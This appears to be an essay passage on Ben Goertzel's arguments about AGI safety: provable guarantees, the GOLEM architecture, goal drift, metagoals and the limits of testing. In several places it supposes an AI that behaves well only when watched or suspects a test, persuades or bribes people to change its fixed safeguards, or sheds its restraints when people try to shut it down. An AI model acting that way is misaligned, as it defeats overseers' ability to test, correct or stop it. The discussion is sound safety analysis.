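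They were more optimistic than Goertzel about physics. They considered the best current theories completely accurate in certain domains, and proposed that the specification should also forbid the AI to take the system outside those domains. A careful chemist could have done something similar by limiting his proof to materials and conditions already tested. The restriction makes the proof more trustworthy, but it also prevents the AI from doing anything really new, and new discoveries are one of the main reasons for wanting an AGI. Physics would not be enough in any case, because whether a molecule is poisonous, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

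The specification is at least as difficult. People disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases, and a measurable proxy for harm may become inaccurate once an AI starts to optimise for it. Dalrymple and colleagues ranked specifications by how much safety they would provide. The highest-ranked specification completely encodes everything humans might want in every context, which is close to what Friendliness requires. Their more practical examples were much narrower, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and chips that provably work only in permitted places.

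Guarantees that hold only within a model can still be very valuable. As Dalrymple and colleagues noted, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade, though nobody proved that the later bridges would stand whatever happened. Goertzel's argument is weakest against guarantees of this kind for machines with a limited job in surroundings that people understand. It is much stronger against a guarantee for an AGI that can rewrite itself and act anywhere, because the model would have to cover almost everything that matters to people. Dalrymple and colleagues also wanted operators to watch for signs that the model was wrong and to have a backup system ready. These precautions are sensible, and they would be unnecessary if the proof guaranteed the AI's safety before it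 ran.

### What AI-generated proofs change

Goertzel and Pitt expected a proof of Friendliness to require dramatic advances in mathematics. This objection is now much weaker. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers in which AI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. The papers construct counterexamples. One is enough to refute the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reported that the proof checker Lean had accepted the proof for one.

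The papers reach the result by two routes. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the route that used mathematics Morrison had helped to develop. Morrison noted, however, that only the other route had a Lean proof so far, and joked that the first might therefore be nonsense. Mathematicians can now rely on a long proof that few of them have read, because a computer has checked every step.

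Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training an AI to prove theorems by letting it interact only with a proof checker, so that it would learn little about the outside world. They also pointed out that checking a proof is far easier than finding one and can be done with a few hundred lines of human-written code. This partly answers Goertzel's fear that proofs about an AGI would be too complex for humans to understand. People who can trust the checker don't need to understand the proof, though they still need to understand the statement being proved.

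Even in mathematics, it takes some care to check that a formal statement matches the intended claim. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) first checked whether the statement in Lean matched the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions. Mathematicians can settle that question by reading the definitions because they agree on what a smooth sphere is, but there is no comparable definition of benefit to humans. The disproof also needed no world model, because a sphere has no surroundings that its definition might leave out.

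AI may help with these tasks too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that it could propose and criticise specifications, and find cases where two candidates give different answers. People would still have to choose between those answers and check the world model against the real world.

Greater skill at finding proofs will not remove the Löbian obstacle either. If T is consistent, there is no proof in T that all of T's proofs are trustworthy, so an AI can't find one. It might still discover a better way around the obstacle than a tower of theories.

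## What Goertzel proposes in place of a guarantee

Goertzel does not want AGI developers to wait for a proof of Friendliness. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt argued that there was a middle course between holding AGI research back and pursuing it recklessly, and they listed nine ways to make a Friendly outcome more likely. They thought nobody could estimate how much these would help, and warned that human history may be a poor guide to a future shared with agents far more intelligent than people.

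### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt propose giving an AGI steadier goals than people have. People pick up and drop goals, and are often wrong about which ones they are pursuing. An AGI could instead have a few explicit top goals, work out subgoals from them, and devote a large part of its activity to them. One of the top goals would be to understand the others better. Each would be linked to a network of related concepts, so that if a rewrite deleted the goal itself, those concepts might still steer the AI in much the same direction. In 2002, however, Goertzel had seen a danger in such networks, because a change to the neighbouring concepts can change what a goal means.

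An AGI would also need teaching. Goertzel and Pitt planned to start with game characters run by OpenCog, with human players as their teachers. The characters would be biased at first towards seeking their teacher's approval, and would also watch how the teacher treated others. Lessons would follow the order in which children learn, since an AGI that has not yet learned to share will get little from lessons about justice. Teachers would have to live by the principles they taught, or the AGI's memories of them would contradict their lessons.

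Goertzel and Pitt wanted the early stages of self-improvement to be slow and to involve people closely. They would give the AGI a strong motivation to consult humans and other AGIs about its rewrites, which is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", the proposal to confine an AI and limit its contact with the world. The AGI would improve more slowly, but they thought it would be less likely to develop in a direction nobody wanted. However, the motivation to consult is itself a goal, and it works as a safeguard only as long as it survives the rewrites.

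They also wanted theory and systems to develop together, so that researchers could revise their ideas about AGI ethics at each stage based on what they observed. This takes time, and they thought starting early was the best way to get it, because the same AGI design would develop more slowly on the computers of the time than on those of ten years later. In 2012 they saw no danger of AGI developing faster than ethical theory. By December 2024, in *Metagoals Endowing*, Goertzel thought AGI was very likely to arrive soon and called the stability of its goals a "somewhat urgent problem".

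One way to gain time would be an "AGI Nanny", a system at least as intelligent as a human, with no tendency to rewrite itself, that would police the world and prevent anyone from building a more advanced AGI too early. Goertzel and Pitt saw no reason in principle why this could not work, but they asked how such a system could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably.

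They also suggested designing AGI that can combine several kinds of ethical knowledge, connecting it closely to the internet and the people who use it, helping people with opposing views agree on values, and creating a community of AGIs that correct one another. They admitted that such a community could do little about a member that suddenly became far more powerful than the rest.

Goertzel and Pitt supported these ideas mainly with theories of human ethical development and analogies with education and open-source software. For example, they argued against copying human motives by citing research on how people abuse unchecked power. They had no experiments on whether an AGI's goals last. Their own virtual characters had drives such as keeping up their energy and seeking company, but the researchers had not chosen these drives with Friendliness in mind. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that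 none of the nine ideas was particularly well understood.

### GOLEM

Goertzel also designed an AGI architecture to preserve its initial goals. He described an early version in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), and later named the design GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) gives an "informal but careful argument" that such a system might keep those goals while radically improving its intelligence. Goertzel calls this property steadfastness.

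An Operating Program controls what the AI does. According to the description in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), also by Goertzel, the AI replaces this program roughly as follows:

1. The Searcher looks for candidate programs.
2. The Predictor estimates how likely each candidate is to lead to each possible future.
3. The Goal Evaluator scores each future by how well it fulfils the goal.
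4. The Metaprogram installs the candidate with the best expected score.

For a candidate P and possible futures W, the expected score is

value(P) = Σ Pr(W given P) × score(W)

where the sum runs over all the futures. The AI also keeps a record of its past states, its actions and its surroundings. A component called the Tester uses this record to choose between Predictors, by working out how well each would have forecast what actually happened.

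The futures that the Goal Evaluator scores include the state of the AI's own programs, and the designers make preserving the architecture part of the goal. A candidate that would probably scrap the Goal Evaluator therefore gets a low score, and the Metaprogram does not select it. GOLEM needs only a favourable estimate to rewrite itself, whereas the agent Fallenstein and Soares described needs a proof.

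GOLEM is therefore only as safe as its Predictor is accurate. The record covers only what happened under earlier programs, so a Predictor can match all of it and still be badly wrong about a program that does something new.

Searching widely also tends to select programs that the Predictor overrates. If a thousand candidates all have a true value of 0.5, and the Predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.8. The AI will then install a mediocre program that the Predictor rated as excellent.

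Goertzel described a fixed and an adaptive version of GOLEM. In the fixed version, the Metaprogram, the Tester, the Goal Evaluator and the structure of the record never change, while in the adaptive version anything can change. He thought the fixed version would be easier to prove safe and the adaptive one better at learning, and he found it peculiar to bind an advanced system permanently to rules written by much less advanced beings. By 2024 he doubted that unchangeable parts would work at all in an AGI at or above the human level. In *Metagoals Endowing* he argued that the adaptable parts would often circumvent the fixed ones, and that the AI might persuade or bribe people to alter them.

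In 2010 Goertzel had been more hopeful about proof. He thought it very likely that someone could prove that the AI would keep its architecture while pursuing its goal, if the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He expected such a proof to be fairly manageable, as long as it placed some limits on self-modification. His objection to guarantees therefore does not extend to every proof about an AI's goals. He got partway through a proof and put it aside for more practical work. The theorem's name, the *Chinese Parent Theorem*, comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep nagging it about its original goals.

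Goertzel thought the really hard problem was the Goal Evaluator, which has to update the goal as the world changes without losing its "spirit". A second evaluator could supervise the first, but it would need a supervisor too. People could define the goal together, but living with a superhuman AGI would change what they wanted, so the goal would also change. Goertzel accepted this, although Yudkowsky wanted something far more durable. Goertzel told one reader that the arrangement "doesn't have to last forever", provided it lasts long enough for people to enhance themselves gradually.

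In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel presented GOLEM as the AI he would build if computing power were no issue, and said it was unclear whether building it would ever be feasible. He still considered it greater progress towards Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had published.

### Where a series of improved goals might end

Goertzel had already discussed goal drift in a 2008 blog post, *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, which offered new ways of thinking about the problem but no answer. In June 2020 he tried a more mathematical approach. He imagined an AI whose goal, G, is to achieve some good A (such as a world in which all sentient beings have plenty of growth, joy and choice), to create an improved goal G1 in the spirit of G, and to fulfil G1. G1 has the same form as G, so it leads to G2, then G3, and so on. Each goal adds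 something to the one before.

Goertzel wanted to know whether the series would converge. If it did, its limit would be a goal that stays the same even when something is added to it. Only an infinite object can have this property. For example, putting another 1 at the front of an endless list of 1s gives the same list. Goertzel represented the limiting goal in a version of set theory that allows a set to contain itself. He then proposed a measure of the distance between goals, and thought it plausible that the series converges under that measure. This was a sketch, and he said there might be better ways to think about the problem.

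Even if the sketch is right, it gives little reassurance to the people who write the first goal. Goertzel compared the series to the Koch snowflake, which starts as a triangle and gains smaller triangles on its sides at every step. The first step adds a third to the triangle's area, and each later step adds four ninths as much as the one before. By the hundredth step the figure hardly changes, but its area is 60 per cent larger than the original triangle's, and more than half of that growth came in the first step.

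The human goals are at the start of the series, where the changes may be largest. Goertzel concluded that an AI far along in the series might be confident of keeping its own goals roughly intact, but that nothing known rules out radical drift before then. The last goal could be very stable yet have little to do with what people wanted.

Goertzel's guess about how AIs' goals will evolve has changed over the years. In 2001 he expected AIs to drift towards indifference to humans. In a remark quoted in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on OpenCog's successor, he suspected that a GOLEM-like system able to update its goals would more likely settle into something "compassionate and beneficial". He offered this as an intuition, and *OpenCog Hyperon* acknowledges that nobody yet understands well how goals evolve in such systems.

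In *Metagoals Endowing*, Goertzel tried to design the drift instead of predicting it. A metagoal is a goal about how to manage one's other goals. One of his metagoals relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule that turns the system's present state, x, into its next one, and let d measure the distance between states. If there is a number c below 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

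for any two states x and y, then applying F again and again leads to a single state that F leaves alone. Goertzel applied a probabilistic version of this to self-modifying AI, with the proofs only roughly sketched.

The theorem also limits how far the system can move from its starting state. If c is 0.9, the total change is at most ten times the first change. But under a fixed rule, the system approaches the same final state wherever it starts, so starting out Friendly does not ensure that the final state is Friendly. The designers would have to build Friendliness into the rule for revising goals.

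Another of his metagoals lets the goals change, but only by a limited amount in a given period. That gives people time to notice a change, though many small changes in the same direction can still add up to a large one. Goertzel also suggested combining metagoals so that a system could set aside both kinds of restraint if it seemed unable to survive or grow under them. An AI that people were trying to shut down might meet that condition, and it would then drop its restraints when they were most needed.

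### Whether better odds are enough

If an AGI could wipe out humanity, a 90 per cent chance of Friendliness may not be enough, because it would still leave a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that nobody could learn from or put right.

Goertzel had argued about this with members of the Singularity Institute for years. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue* he recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer from the institute, said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity. She reasoned that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be Friendly. Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI Friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it with care and bring it into society. Salamon replied that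 some risk remained, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry.

Goertzel's reply is effective against the claim that disaster is almost certain, because designers choose from a small and unusual part of the space of possible minds. It doesn't answer Salamon's second point, which Goertzel dismissed as a platitude. Muehlhauser conceded that, in his view, nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the institute's stronger claim, but a risk can be too high to accept without being close to certain.

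The two men also discussed an AI whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such an AI was unlikely to change its goal. Goertzel's intuition was that a highly intelligent system in close contact with the world would drift away from such a stupid goal, though he had no rigorous argument for this. If intelligent systems do drift away from some goals, he also needs a reason to think they would not drift away from the goal of benefiting humans.

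A better reply to Salamon is that waiting is risky too. Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were very unlikely to ban AGI research, and that a failed ban could push the work towards countries less concerned with ethics. Suppose a careful team could build an AGI now with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, or wait until research had cut the risk to 2 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a reckless rival will finish first, with a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, waiting brings the total risk to 11.6 per cent and is the worse choice. If that chance is only 10 per cent, the total is 6.8 per cent and the team should wait. These figures are invented, and Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could estimate how much their own measures would help. Their case for going ahead therefore depends heavily on judgement about what rivals will do.

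Goertzel has continued to oppose both the demand for proof and predictions of doom. In May 2024 he responded to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues with the post *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. In October 2025 he replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He told Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, that over his career he had become more convinced of the "radical good" that AGI could do.

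Goertzel has also begun to report on agents that modify themselves. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he described Max, an agent that runs on OmegaClaw, a system from his Hyperon project. Max prompted Goertzel to write a mathematical paper about honesty in highly intelligent agents, then applied the paper to its own past behaviour and modified itself accordingly. Goertzel hopes for this kind of self-examination, but one episode is weak evidence that an agent has become more honest, because an agent that had only learned what its developer likes to hear might have done much the same.

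### The limits of testing

Without a proof, developers have to rely largely on what they observe. Goertzel's plan to develop theory and systems together assumes that researchers can learn something about an AI's goals from its behaviour at one stage before they move on to the next. An AI that wants its teacher's approval has a reason to behave well while the teacher is watching, whatever it would do when unobserved.

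An AI may also suspect that someone is testing it. Even if the suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, good behaviour is then weaker evidence of what it will do when it believes the situation is real.

Suppose testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no bad behaviour. If the trials are representative of ordinary use, they can be 95 per cent confident that the AI misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the AI suspects a test in 900 of the trials and the testers count only the other 100, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 per cent.
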